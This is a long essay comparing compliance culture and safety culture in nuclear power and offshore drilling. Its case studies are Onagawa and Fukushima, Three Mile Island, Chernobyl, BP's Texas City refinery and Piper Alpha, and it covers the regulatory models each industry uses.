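# Compliance Culture and Safety Culture in Nuclear Power and Offshore Drilling, and Their Lessons for Frontier AI

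## What compliance and safety culture mean, and how the two industries are governed

Compliance culture is an organization's habit of treating the regulator's satisfaction as the goal of its safety work. Safety culture is the set of shared values, attitudes and habits that determine how seriously an organization treats hazards, including those no rule covers. Regulators, engineers and accident investigators have argued about how the two are related since the late 1970s, mostly in nuclear power and offshore oil and gas, where major accidents are rare but can do enormous damage.

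On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-east Japan sent a tsunami into several nuclear plants on the coast. Tohoku Electric Power Company's Onagawa plant was about 80 kilometres from the epicentre, and Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi plant was about 150 kilometres away (National Research Council, *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety*, 2014). The two plants had similar reactors of similar age and the same regulator (Ryu and Meshkati, 2014). Onagawa's three reactors shut down safely, but three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi melted down.

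Part of the difference goes back to 1968. *Tsunami evaluation and countermeasures at Onagawa Nuclear Power Plant* (Sasagawa and Hirata, 2012), written by two engineers at Tohoku Electric, describes how the company planned its first reactor there. Old documents and interviews suggested a tsunami of about 3 metres, the estimate listed for the 1970 licence application. But the company had also convened nine experts in civil engineering, geophysics and related fields. They warned that an earthquake further south, like one in the year 869, might cause a higher tsunami than those in recent memory, and they advised putting the plant at about 15 metres. The company built it at 14.8 metres. When it planned a second reactor in the 1980s, it sent its own staff to look for traces of the 869 tsunami on the Sendai plain. The 2011 tsunami reached about 13 metres, and the earthquake had just lowered the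 site by about one metre, so the water stopped less than a metre below the level of the plant.

This is the company's own account, and its engineers already favoured a site level of around 15 metres before the experts reported. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), a think tank, judged the Fukushima accident preventable and faulted both TEPCO and its regulator for falling short of international best practice. This does not establish that TEPCO had met every Japanese rule, but it suggests that the regulator's approval was poor evidence that a plant could survive a large wave. The two companies cannot simply be ranked, because TEPCO also ran Fukushima Daini, a few kilometres down the coast, where operators improvised a safe shutdown after the tsunami hit the plant hard. Still, *Learning from non-failure of Onagawa nuclear power station* (2020) credits Onagawa's survival partly to safety cultures that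 developed over the plant's life, including one specific to tsunamis.

### Compliance culture and paper compliance

Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, is a plainer case of a company that satisfied its inspector. In March 1979, one of the plant's reactors lost cooling water and its core partly melted. President Carter's commission on the accident examined how Metropolitan Edison, the utility running the plant, trained its control-room operators. According to Time magazine's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*, the commissioners concluded that the training met federal regulations and that the regulations were "shallow". The required training was no use to the operators during the accident.

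The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, in *Attitudes and practices* (1979), saw a wider habit behind this: "The satisfaction of regulatory requirements is equated with safety." The Commission thought the rules had become so long and complex that complying with them could work against safety. Even an organization that aims only to comply can fail to do so. In the same weeks, the federal regulator proposed fining Metropolitan Edison $155,000, the legal maximum, for safety violations at the plant.

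In *Developing Safety Culture in Nuclear Activities* (1998), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, later described the same habit as the first of three stages. In a Stage I organization, "mere compliance with rules and regulations is considered adequate", and people regard safety as a "required nuisance". Stage II managers care about safety even when no regulator is pressing them, and they manage it by targets, like the rest of the business. Stage III managers assume that safety can always improve and try to deal with problems before they happen. After a mistake, Stage I managers blame whoever broke the rule, Stage II managers add procedures and retraining, and Stage III managers ask what in the work itself let the mistake happen. The agency added that one organization can show traits of all three stages at once.

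It also gave a reason why obedience can be dangerous. If a hazard changes unexpectedly during a job, the safe response is to stop and consult management without fear of criticism. Workers trained only to follow orders may carry on.

Paper compliance is a narrower term for documents that satisfy a requirement without reducing the danger behind it. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), by an official in Australia's offshore safety section, reviews experience with the safety case, a documented argument to a regulator that an installation's major hazards are under control. It reports that inspectors who compare the document with the installation sometimes find a poor installation behind a flattering document, and sometimes a well-run installation whose document undersells it. The quality of the document is therefore a weak guide to the quality of the installation.

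### Where the phrase "safety culture" comes from

In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), an expert panel that advises the head of the IAEA, reviewed the accident that year and used the term "safety culture" in its summary report.

The Chernobyl accident showed why following rules looked insufficient for safety. *Chernobyl*, by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, reports a later finding that the operators made their reactor dangerously unstable without violating certain vital operating policies, because nobody had written those policies. Nobody had also told them how important it was to keep a minimum reactivity margin (roughly, enough control-rod capacity in the core), or how hazardous that type of reactor was at low power. A compliance inspection would have found no violations on those points.

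INSAG used the term "safety culture" in 1986 without defining it, and people interpreted it as they liked. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the group defined it as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear safety issues get, as an overriding priority, the attention their significance warrants. INSAG also said that sound procedures are not enough if people carry them out mechanically. Before starting a task, a worker should ask what could go wrong, what the consequences would be and what to do if a fault occurs. INSAG expected every reader to reply "But this is what we do already", so it added a long list of questions that organizations could use to examine themselves.

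INSAG also expects the same workers to understand the procedures, comply with them and avoid shortcuts. Safety culture in its sense therefore includes compliance, and a compliance culture is deficient because it requires nothing more.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses a different definition, which it took from an official advisory committee on nuclear installations. The HSE's *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* defines safety culture as the product of the values, beliefs, skills and habits of an organization's individuals and groups. These determine how committed the organization is to managing health and safety, what approach it takes, and how well it does so. Investigators on both sides of the Atlantic have adopted this definition, including those who examined the Deepwater Horizon accident.

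INSAG defines safety culture as something good that an organization either has or lacks, while under the HSE's definition every organization has a safety culture, whether good or bad. "The company had no safety culture" and "the company had a poor safety culture" are therefore often the same criticism. The HSE notes in *Why is organisational culture important?* that many companies use the term more loosely, to mean their workers' inclination to follow rules. The regulator finds that managers matter more, for instance when they have an unconscious bias towards production.

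### Personal safety and process safety

Personal safety, or occupational safety, is the prevention of everyday injuries such as slips, falls and cuts. Process safety is the prevention of rare, large accidents such as explosions, blowouts and toxic releases. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council, in *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012), call process safety "system safety" and explain why a good injury record is little evidence of it. Large accidents mostly arise from causes that injury-prevention programmes do not address, such as a corroded gas line.

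Managers can easily confuse personal safety with process safety, which is the prevention of disasters such as explosions, because injuries are frequent enough to count. A site with hundreds of workers has a meaningful injury rate every year, but it may go decades without an explosion while its equipment decays. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, federal investigators faulted the company for measuring and rewarding personal safety rather than process safety.

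### How a reactor fails

A nuclear reactor makes heat by splitting atoms, and water carries the heat away. Inserting the control rods stops the splitting within seconds, but the radioactive products in the fuel keep decaying and giving off heat. This heat is about 6 or 7 per cent of full power at shutdown and still around half a per cent a day later, which is many megawatts in a large reactor. Pumps must therefore keep water moving through the core long after shutdown, and in most plants those pumps need electricity.

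If cooling stops, the water boils away and uncovers the fuel. The metal tubes around the fuel overheat and react with steam, producing hydrogen, which can explode. Eventually the fuel melts. Whether radioactive material then reaches the public depends on the containment, the heavy structure around the reactor.

Onagawa came closer to this sequence than its good reputation suggests. According to the National Research Council, the earthquake cut four of the plant's five outside power lines. Emergency diesel generators started, but the tsunami then flooded the cooling pumps for two of the five running generators. The other three supplied power until the outside lines were restored the next day. At Fukushima Daiichi, the tsunami disabled the backup power of the reactors that melted down.

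### How an offshore well fails

An oil well connects the surface to rock whose fluids are under great pressure. In Gulf of Mexico wells more than 20,000 feet deep, that pressure can exceed 20,000 pounds per square inch. Several barriers are meant to prevent a blowout, which is an uncontrolled escape of oil and gas up the well.

While a crew drills, the main barrier is mud, a dense fluid that fills the hole and pushes down on the oil and gas harder than they push up. If the mud is too light, or the crew removes it too soon, gas enters the well. The gas expands as it rises and drives mud out at the top, which leaves less weight on the reservoir and lets in more gas. The crew can close the well and pump in heavier mud if it notices early, but if it notices late, gas may spread over the rig, where the engines could ignite it.

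The crew lines the hole with steel pipe, called casing, and pumps cement into the gap between the pipe and the rock. When the cement sets, it should form a barrier that seals off the reservoir, so that the crew can safely remove the mud. This barrier has to last.

The last resort is the blowout preventer, a stack of heavy valves on top of the well, which sits on the seabed in deep water. Some of the valves close around the drill pipe, and others are meant to cut through the pipe and shut the well completely. A 2012 report by the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council found that companies rarely, if ever, tested a blowout preventer in the field as a complete system. They tested the components and assumed the whole would work. No regulation required a full test, which is difficult and expensive and might wear the equipment.

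Responsibility is also divided differently in offshore drilling. INSAG could place formal responsibility for a nuclear plant on one operating organization with its own staff, whereas an offshore operator plans the well and hires other companies to do most of the work. BP was the operator at Macondo, the Gulf of Mexico well where a blowout killed 11 people in April 2010. Transocean owned and ran the rig, Deepwater Horizon, and Halliburton did the cementing.

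### The regulators

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which began work in 1975, licenses and inspects civilian reactors and writes their safety rules. The Minerals Management Service, an Interior Department bureau created in 1982, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the revenue and oversaw the companies' safety.

The Interior Department broke up the Minerals Management Service after the Macondo blowout, partly because of the conflict between earning money from drilling and regulating it. By 2011 the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management handled leasing, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) handled safety, and a separate office collected revenue. On 10 July 2026 the department recombined leasing and safety in the Marine Minerals Administration, leaving revenue separate. The department's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*,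 argues that reviews of the disaster traced it mainly to company failures and not to the old bureau's structure, and adds that the safety rules adopted since 2010 remain in force. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports objections from Democrats and environmentalists that the merger undoes a central reform. The presidential inquiry into the spill gives their objection some support. *Changing Business as Usual*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, blamed the companies at length, but it also found American permitting, standards and oversight inadequate and called for an independent safety authority.

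Britain's Department of Energy both promoted North Sea production and oversaw offshore safety. After the Piper Alpha platform burned in 1988, killing 167 people, safety oversight moved to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), a general workplace regulator created under a 1974 law.

### Prescriptive rules and goal-setting regulation

A prescriptive rule specifies which equipment or method a company must use. Goal-setting regulation sets the required result and leaves the company to choose and justify its method. Wilkinson illustrates both from British factory law. The Power Press Regulations of 1965 required an appointed person to inspect and test every safety device on a press after its tools were set and before anyone used it. The Factories Act of 1961 required "every dangerous part of machinery" to be "securely fenced", and left the factory owner to work out which parts were dangerous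 and what fencing would suffice.

Owners and inspectors can easily check compliance with the press rule, but it covers only the hazards its drafters had thought of. In a fast-changing industry the drafters fall behind, as American offshore regulators did when drilling moved into deep water. The fencing rule also covers machines invented after 1961, but it requires the owner to analyse the danger and the inspector to be able to tell a good analysis from a bad one.

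British law moved towards setting goals after an inquiry led by Lord Robens reported in 1972. The HSE has since worked from the principle that whoever creates a risk is responsible for controlling it as far as is "reasonably practicable", so a larger risk justifies a larger expense. This test, called "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), requires a company to keep reducing risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

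Wilkinson favours goals but does not dismiss detailed rules. He writes that many people credited the power-press regulations with a dramatic fall in accidents, and he suspects that the rules would have achieved less without active factory inspectors.

### Four views of what prevents disaster

INSAG holds that the operating company's culture is the deciding factor in safety, and the US Chemical Safety Board argued similarly when it traced the Texas City explosion to causes embedded in the refinery's culture. Lord Robens, Lord Cullen (the judge who investigated Piper Alpha) and the HSE hold that the law should set goals and make companies show how they will meet them. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island wanted the nuclear industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence" alongside strict federal standards. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear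 Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 to inspect and grade one another. The National Commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill partly supports the view that binding rules and penalties must come first. It concluded that offshore companies would not reduce the risk of accidents enough without effective government oversight, and that oversight would not suffice unless the industry also transformed its safety culture.

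## The view that the company's own culture decides: BP before Deepwater Horizon

Between 2000 and 2006, BP had a gas leak on a North Sea platform, a fatal explosion at a refinery in Texas, an oil spill in Alaska and three serious failures at a refinery in Scotland. The sites did different work, in two countries and under several regulators, but BP ran them all. This makes BP the best evidence for INSAG's view that an operating company's culture decides how safe it is.

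The case against BP's culture comes from three American inquiries. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot fine anyone, published its report on the Texas explosion in March 2007. Two months earlier, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker, had reported on all five of BP's American refineries. The National Commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill later reviewed the company's record in the *Lessons Learned* part of its report and called BP's safety lapses "chronic". Before the worst of these accidents, people inside BP had accurately described the danger in writing, but the company carried on much as before.

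### Grangemouth and Forties Alpha

In the two weeks from 29 May 2000, BP's Grangemouth complex on the Firth of Forth had a power failure that forced an emergency shutdown, then a burst steam main, then a fire in a unit that makes petrol. An HSE investigation found that BP's head office set high expectations which the site did not consistently meet, for "organisational and cultural reasons", and that managers had not noticed the decline early enough. It also found that BP's maintenance and control of the plant fell short of what the law required.

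BP's chief executive told staff that October that the company would learn from Grangemouth, and in 2004 three of its senior process safety engineers published the lessons. They warned against judging process safety by injury figures, and wrote that pressure on costs had discouraged staff from raising questions until "eventually staff stopped asking". One of the three managed process safety at the Texas City refinery. The Chemical Safety Board nevertheless found that many BP managers, including senior executives, knew little of these lessons.

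On 27 November 2003 a corroded gas line burst on BP's Forties Alpha platform and flooded it with methane. The day was windy and nothing sparked, so the gas did not ignite. Oberon Houston, an engineer on board, later told the National Commission that BP was preparing to sell the declining field and was running it as cheaply as it could. "No one's ever asked to cut corners or take a risk," he said, but it often ended that way. This is one man's account, and he had since resigned from BP. Still, it matches what BP's own engineers wrote about Grangemouth, and the pressure he described would not appear in written instructions.

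### How the Texas City tower overflowed

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, near Houston, killed 15 people and injured 180. It began in a unit that makes high-octane ingredients for petrol, where the crew was refilling a 52-metre-tall distillation tower after a month of maintenance. The tower separates liquid hydrocarbons into a lighter and a heavier part.

In normal operation, a valve lets the heavy part out of the bottom about as fast as new liquid comes in, so only a shallow pool collects there. The instrument that measured the pool's depth covered only the bottom 2.7 metres of the tower. The written procedure was to fill the tower to the middle of the instrument's range, but operators usually went higher because too little liquid could damage the furnace that heats the tower's contents. In 15 of 19 start-ups over five years, the liquid rose past the top of the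 range, so nobody could tell how deep it was.

The night crew filled the tower until the instrument read 99 per cent. One alarm sounded. A second, independent alarm, set slightly higher, failed to sound, and nobody noticed. The true level was already about 4 metres. The crew then stopped and left the day shift a one-line log entry that did not show which steps of the procedure they had finished.

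The day shift started pumping again at 9.51 a.m. with the outlet valve closed. The operators had probably misunderstood one another about which storage tanks were full, and a faulty gauge showed liquid leaving the tower when little or none was. The operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. The only supervisor who knew the unit left at 10.47 because of a family emergency, and BP sent nobody to replace him.

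Once the liquid had submerged the level instrument, the reading depended on the liquid's density. The density fell as the furnace warmed the liquid, so the reading fell towards normal while the tower filled.

| Time | Actual level | Level on the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| 11.16 a.m. | 20 m | 2.6 m (93%) |
| 11.50 a.m. | 30 m | 2.6 m (88%) |
| 12.42 p.m. | 43 m | 2.4 m (80%) |
| 1.04 p.m. | 48 m | 2.4 m (78%) |

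At 12.41 the pressure in the tower rose. The operators thought it was overheating, so they cut the fuel to the furnace and began to open the outlet valve. Liquid started to leave at 12.59, but this made things worse for a while, because the hot liquid coming out passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the cold liquid going in. The contents of the tower heated quickly, swelled and began to boil, and at 1.14 p.m. they spilled over the top.

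The overflow ran into a pipe that dropped 45 metres to three relief valves. The weight of the liquid in the pipe roughly tripled the pressure on the valves, and they opened for six minutes. They discharged into a drum whose tall stack was open to the air, a design from the 1950s. A flare system would have caught the liquid and burned the vapour. Instead, the drum filled and liquid shot out of the top of the stack like a geyser.

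The liquid broke into droplets as it fell and evaporated into a cloud covering about 18,600 square metres. A diesel pickup truck was idling less than eight metres from the drum. Witnesses saw or heard its engine race when the vapour reached it, and a backfire most likely ignited the cloud. All 15 people killed were contractors who had no part in the start-up. They were working in or near temporary trailers, the closest of which was 37 metres from the drum.

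### Old equipment and two rounds of cuts

The operators had broken the written procedure, but the Chemical Safety Board looked further because earlier start-ups had gone much the same way. The control computer had recorded them all, and no manager had looked into any of them. Supervisors knew before the start-up that the level instrument was unreliable, but put off repairing it because the schedule was too tight. One supervisor stopped the alarm checks for lack of time, then initialled the form to say they were complete. The Board found the same "check the box" habit of paper compliance across the refinery.

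In 1992 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cited a similar drum and stack at the refinery as unsafe. Amoco, which then owned the site, argued that the design met industry standards, and OSHA withdrew the citation. In 1997 Amoco replaced this unit's drum with another of the same kind, although its own standards called for a flare. The replacement was the drum that later overflowed. BP merged with Amoco in 1999, and in 2002 its engineers proposed a flare for the unit, but managers chose a cheaper option.

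Money was short because BP's chief executive had set a target in 1999 of cutting cash costs across the merged company by at least 25 per cent. The head of one refinery thought this unsafe and refused to make the full cut. The Texas City refinery came close, cutting its costs by 23 per cent in one year. It reduced maintenance, inspection staff, training courses and fire drills, and its central training department eventually shrank from 28 people to eight.

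In 2002 a new director found the refinery "in complete decline" and ordered a study. The study team warned of a possible major accident, citing more than 80 hydrocarbon leaks in two years. A follow-up analysis traced the problems to a decade of reduced maintenance spending. Three people died at the refinery in 2004, yet executives in London ordered another 25 per cent cut for 2005. The refinery's manager objected and got less than half of the money restored.

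The 2005 cut came too late to have worn out any equipment by March, so it matters mainly as evidence of how executives responded to warnings. The cuts of the 1990s are more likely to have been a cause, but Amoco made most of them. Capital spending fell by 84 per cent between 1992 and 2000, and BP arrived only in 1999. Maintenance spending then rose by a third in 2003 and 2004, although much of the increase paid for breakdowns. The Baker Panel said that it lacked the information to conclude whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety, but it did find that BP had not always made sure that enough money and staff went to process safety.

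### Why managers trusted the injury rate

Half of the refinery's bonus scheme depended on costs and a tenth on safety. In 2003 and 2004 the scheme's only safety measure was the recordable injury rate, the number of injuries and illnesses a year for every 100 full-time workers. BP counted a death the same as any other injury, and OSHA's version of the rate leaves deaths out.

In the spring of 2004 a furnace pipe burst at the Texas City refinery, causing a $30 million fire, and a contractor fell to his death. In July the refinery reported its "best ever" injury rate. In September two more workers died when hot water and steam escaped from a pipe they were opening. BP's refining executives still raised the scores that set the site's bonuses. One of them told investigators that they had considered stepping in at Texas City but did not because the injury rate was improving.

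Part of the explanation is that managers believed unsafe acts by workers caused 90 per cent of injuries. They trained nearly the whole workforce to watch for such acts and collected 48,000 observations in 2004, but the programme rarely looked at equipment or at management's own decisions. Some workers also feared punishment and did not report every incident, so the reported figures may have been too low. OSHA made the same mistake as BP by directing its inspections towards sites with high injury rates, so a refinery with a low rate attracted less attention.

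People attended to what BP paid them for. In 2002 the refinery completed 95 per cent of the corrective actions from its process safety work, but in 2004 it completed 79 per cent. The manager responsible said the decline followed BP's 2003 decision to drop this measure from the bonus formula. Consultants who studied the refinery in late 2004 saw a similar incentive in managers' careers. Injuries counted against a manager at once, whereas the result of a postponed repair might appear "on someone else's watch", and Texas City had had nine plant managers since 1997.

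### What the Baker Panel did and found

BP set up the Baker Panel in October 2005, at the Chemical Safety Board's urging, and paid for it. Its 11 members included a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear reactors and a trade union's specialist in refinery safety. Panel members and staff interviewed more than 700 people and read more than 340,000 pages of documents. They interviewed hourly workers without a company lawyer or union official in the room, although BP's lawyers sat in on interviews with senior managers.

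The panel wrote 65 statements about process safety, for instance that workers do not bother to report minor incidents, and asked refinery staff and contractors whether they agreed. About 7,450 people, 72 per cent of those eligible, replied anonymously. No other company had used the questionnaire, so the panel could not tell from the answers whether BP was worse than its competitors.

The panel's technical consultants spent two weeks at each of four refineries. At Texas City they mostly relied on an audit that BP had commissioned under its settlement with OSHA, which they could observe.

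A year after Texas City, the consultants found a hazard at the Whiting refinery in Indiana serious enough to report immediately. Several relief valves on a tower had rupture disks beneath them, thin seals that burst at a set pressure so the valve can relieve it. Pressure had built up between disk and valve, which can stop a disk from bursting when it should. Operators had logged the problem at seven of the eight valves every quarter for two years, but nobody had fixed it. BP corrected it quickly once the consultants reported it.

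The panel found serious weaknesses in process safety culture at all five refineries, including lax operating discipline and tolerance of serious departures from safe practice. Its description of BP's audits closely fits a compliance culture. The auditors mainly checked that legally required systems existed, and BP did not use the audits to find out whether those systems were making the plants safer. By the time reports reached the top of the refining business, they no longer gave separate figures for each refinery.

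The five refineries differed, however. The panel praised the open and trusting atmosphere at Cherry Point, in Washington State, and found Carson, in California, generally good too. Texas City, Toledo and Whiting lacked that trust. All five had the same owner and worked under the same federal safety law, so neither can explain the difference. Cherry Point and Carson had come to BP when it bought the oil company ARCO in 2000, which suggests that a site can keep the habits of a previous owner for years. This supports the view that culture matters, but weakens the idea that a single BP culture explains everything.

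### Prudhoe Bay and the monitor's verdict

In March 2006, while the panel was at work, BP's pipelines at Prudhoe Bay, Alaska, leaked 212,252 gallons of oil onto the tundra, the worst spill recorded on the state's North Slope. According to the National Commission, the leak went unnoticed for as long as five days, and BP had maintained and inspected the pipes poorly. Corrosion caused the leak, as it had caused the Forties Alpha leak in a different part of the world little more than two years earlier.

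The panel had recommended that an independent expert report every year on BP's progress. The expert's report on 2009 said that the refineries had met nearly all of that year's milestones on schedule. BP had written most of the new standards and procedures it needed, but "much work remains to be done to fully implement them".

The Macondo well blew out less than four months after the end of that year. Apart from the timing, there is little evidence that BP had met its targets without changing its culture. The expert was monitoring refineries, and a separate part of the company drilled wells. BP's drilling operations in the Gulf of Mexico also reportedly had an excellent safety record until then. If a poor company-wide culture caused the earlier accidents, that record needs explaining, perhaps as luck or as another case of trusting the wrong figures.

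### The laws BP broke

BP broke the law in all four cases. In 2002 a Scottish court fined it £1 million for failing to maintain and control the Grangemouth plant as British safety law required. It admitted illegally letting pipes corrode on Forties Alpha and paid a $290,000 fine. After the Texas City explosion, OSHA cited it for 301 wilful violations, in which a company knowingly disregards the rules or is plainly indifferent to them. BP paid $21 million, then the largest fine in OSHA's history. It later pleaded guilty to a felony under the Clean Air Act and paid another $50 million. It also paid more than $20 million in fines and restitution for violating the Clean Water Act at Prudhoe Bay.

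So BP had not obeyed every rule before these disasters. At Texas City it had satisfied its inspectors without complying with the law. OSHA had inspected the refinery several times in the years before 2005, mostly after deaths, and had not recognized that a catastrophe was likely. The Chemical Safety Board found that few OSHA inspectors had the training to examine such a plant for process hazards.

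The explosion cost BP more than $1.5 billion, far more than the fines, so a company that weighed costs and benefits correctly would have had good reason to prevent it. Supporters of the culture view can fairly say that BP's managers failed to see the risk, or had learned not to look for it.

### Is "culture" a label for accidents after the fact?

A sceptic can object that investigators take any explosion as proof of a bad safety culture and then use that culture to explain the explosion. The HSE's definition of safety culture makes this easy, because it covers nearly everything that people in an organization think and do.

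At Texas City, though, BP's auditors and consultants diagnosed the culture before the explosion. The internal auditors wrote in 2003 that the site had to break a culture that tolerated exceptions to safety standards. In late 2004 the consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112, and in January 2005 they reported that people felt an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". In February the safety manager emailed that he believed the refinery was "on the verge of something bigger happening". The refinery's safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, included a warning that the site was likely to kill someone within 12 to 18 months. Two days later the refinery's manager, who had read and accepted the consultants' findings, told supervisors that their safety performance in 2005 "may be the best ever".

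Using these documents avoids circular reasoning but not selection bias. Investigators read BP's files because a BP refinery had exploded, and other companies may have equally alarming memos about plants that never explode. There is little evidence for comparing Texas City with other plants. Senior contractors told the consultants that it had hazards they would not find at other plants nearby, and an industry ranking for 2004 put it 79th of 82 American refineries for keeping its equipment available to run. But the Baker Panel wrote that it was "under no illusion" that such weaknesses were confined to BP. If they were common, they cannot by themselves explain why Texas City exploded and other refineries did not.

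Decisions that executives made about budgets, staffing and bonuses account for much, but not all, of what the investigators called culture. When the panel reported, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) said that safety culture is "created at the top", which comes close to saying that it consists of what senior managers pay for and reward. But nobody in London decided that a supervisor should initial checks he had not finished, or that operators at Whiting should log a blocked safety device for two years. The idea of culture also covers what people had come to regard as normal, which helps to explain why BP could publish the lessons of Grangemouth and still not act on them.

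Even so, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board did not rely on culture alone to prevent another accident. It asked OSHA to make companies assess the safety effects of mergers, staff cuts and budget cuts before carrying them out, as they already had to do for changes to equipment. According to the board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025), 25 of its 26 recommendations from the accident had led to acceptable action, and only the request to OSHA was still open.

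## The view that law should set goals, not methods: Piper Alpha and the safety case

The Chemical Safety Board wanted OSHA to make companies think about safety before they cut staff or budgets. British law requires much more of offshore oil producers. An operator must persuade the HSE to accept its safety case before work starts. Lord Cullen proposed this system in his report on the Piper Alpha fire. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins, in *Explaining "Safety Case"* (2012), recommended it to American regulators after the Macondo blowout. Both men think detailed rules encourage managers to check whether they have complied and then stop thinking.

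### The rules before Piper Alpha

Britain first let companies drill in the North Sea with hardly any safety law. Paterson (2011), in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*, describes how the government in 1964 copied its 1935 licence terms for drilling on land and told companies to follow an industry code that had no legal force. In December 1965 the BP-operated rig Sea Gem sank, killing 13 people. The inquiry thought the industry so complex that generalisations could be "both inapt and dangerous", but it still recommended a detailed legal code.

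Parliament passed the enabling Act in 1971, and officials took until 1980 to finish the eleven sets of regulations. The last set, which covered well control, came after Piper Alpha had been producing oil for more than three years.

The 1974 law that followed the Robens report had replaced much of this kind of detail on land with a general duty to keep workers safe so far as is reasonably practicable. From 1977 the government also applied that duty offshore, on top of the detailed rules, and left the Department of Energy to enforce both. An official committee reviewed the arrangement in 1980 and recommended keeping it. Two members dissented, warning that the regulator and the industry might have "shared values".

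### The pump and the missing valve

Occidental Petroleum ran Piper Alpha, a platform about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen. It was designed to produce oil, but from 1978 it also exported gas. Macleod and Richardson (2018) describe in *Piper Alpha* how Occidental put the new gas equipment beside the control room and underneath the radio room and living quarters. The original safety design had assumed that the worst event would be a fire, and Occidental did not effectively revisit that assumption when gas added the danger of an explosion.

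Treating the gas left a liquid called condensate, which was mostly propane. Two pumps, A and B, alternately pushed it into the pipeline that carried the oil ashore. On 6 July 1988 pump A was out of service for repairs to its motor coupling. Fitters had also removed its pressure relief valve for testing and had almost certainly closed the open pipe with a metal plate, without checking that the plate was leak-tight. The valve belonged on the floor above the pump, about 15 metres away, so nobody standing at the pump would readily have noticed that it was missing.

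Occidental tracked such jobs with a permit-to-work system. A permit is a form that authorises work on a piece of equipment and warns everyone else that the work is unfinished. Pump A had separate permits for the motor and the valve, with no cross-reference between them. The valve job was incomplete when the day shift ended at 6 p.m., so the supervisor suspended its permit and handed it in without telling the operators. The outgoing shift told the incoming one about the motor but not the valve.

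Accounts differ on where the valve permit was that night. Macleod and Richardson write that staff kept suspended permits in the safety office and filed them by trade, not by location. Steve Rae, an electrician who survived, said in the National Academies' *The Piper Alpha and the Deepwater Horizon* (2018) that someone had failed to put it in the right tray. Either way, the night operators knew only about the motor work, which nobody had started.

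At about 9.45 p.m. pump B stopped and would not restart. According to Rae, losing both pumps threatened the platform's power supply. The operators probably decided to bring pump A back into use, which meant reconnecting its electricity and opening its valves. The valves were not locked. Cullen concluded that as little as 30 kilograms of condensate then escaped past the loose plate in about 30 seconds and exploded at about 10 p.m. He could call this only the most likely cause, because the key witnesses were dead and most of the equipment lay on the seabed.

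### How the pipelines fed the fire

The explosion wrecked the control room and broke an oil pipe in the next module, which started a large fire. Water might have cooled the steel and the pipelines, but the fire pumps did not start. Occidental switched them from automatic to manual whenever divers were in the sea, which was most of the time, so that the intakes could not suck a diver in. This personal safety measure weakened process safety for all 226 people on board. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), a summary of Cullen's findings, notes that a 1983 audit had recommended ending the practice. Smoke and fire kept anyone from reaching the pumps to start them by hand. Even if the pumps had started, many sprinklers might not have worked, because tests two months earlier had found about half the heads in the worst-hit module blocked.

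Two other platforms, Texaco's Tartan and Occidental's Claymore, sent their oil ashore through the same pipeline. They kept producing for up to an hour after the explosion, partly because it had cut off communication with Piper Alpha. Rae said that Claymore's manager also waited for permission from Occidental's onshore emergency centre. The emergency valve on Piper Alpha's end of the pipeline had not closed tightly, so oil from both platforms flowed backwards onto Piper Alpha and burned in a pool beside the high-pressure gas pipelines.

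The pipeline from Tartan burst at about 10.20 p.m. and at first released about three tonnes of gas a second. A second pipeline burst at 10.50, killing two rescuers and the six men they had just pulled from the sea. The pipeline to Claymore burst at 11.20. The Society of Petroleum Engineers' *Process Safety* attributes the scale of the disaster mainly to the gas in these three pipelines. Shutting down gas production on the other platforms would have made little difference, because the pipelines would have taken days to empty. Stopping the oil sooner would probably have helped.

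Smoke covered the helicopter deck within about a minute, and nobody managed to launch a lifeboat. Many men gathered in the living quarters, as their training required, and waited for instructions that never came. Eighty-one of them died there of smoke inhalation. The 61 survivors reached the sea on their own, some climbing down ropes and others jumping from as high as 50 metres. The 167 dead included two rescuers.

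Occidental's managers knew that a large gas fire could destroy the platform's unprotected steel within 10 to 15 minutes. About a year before the disaster, an engineering report warned them that such a fire could prevent a safe evacuation, but they thought such a fire too unlikely to act on. In September 1987 a worker died on Piper Alpha in an accident that exposed faults in the permits and shift handovers. Occidental pleaded guilty to an offence over his death but did not substantially improve the permit system.

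### What the inspectors missed

The Department of Energy inspected Piper Alpha in June 1987 and again in June 1988, a few weeks before the fire. Cullen called these inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use" as a test of the platform's safety. Vielvoye (1990) reported in the *Oil & Gas Journal* that the inspectors had missed clear-cut faults they could easily have found. Cullen blamed persistent understaffing and poor guidance. In the parliamentary debate on his report (Hansard, 1990), the opposition's energy spokesman said the department had employed eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations at the time of the disaster. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, replied that the department now had 60 inspectors, twice as many as in 1980.

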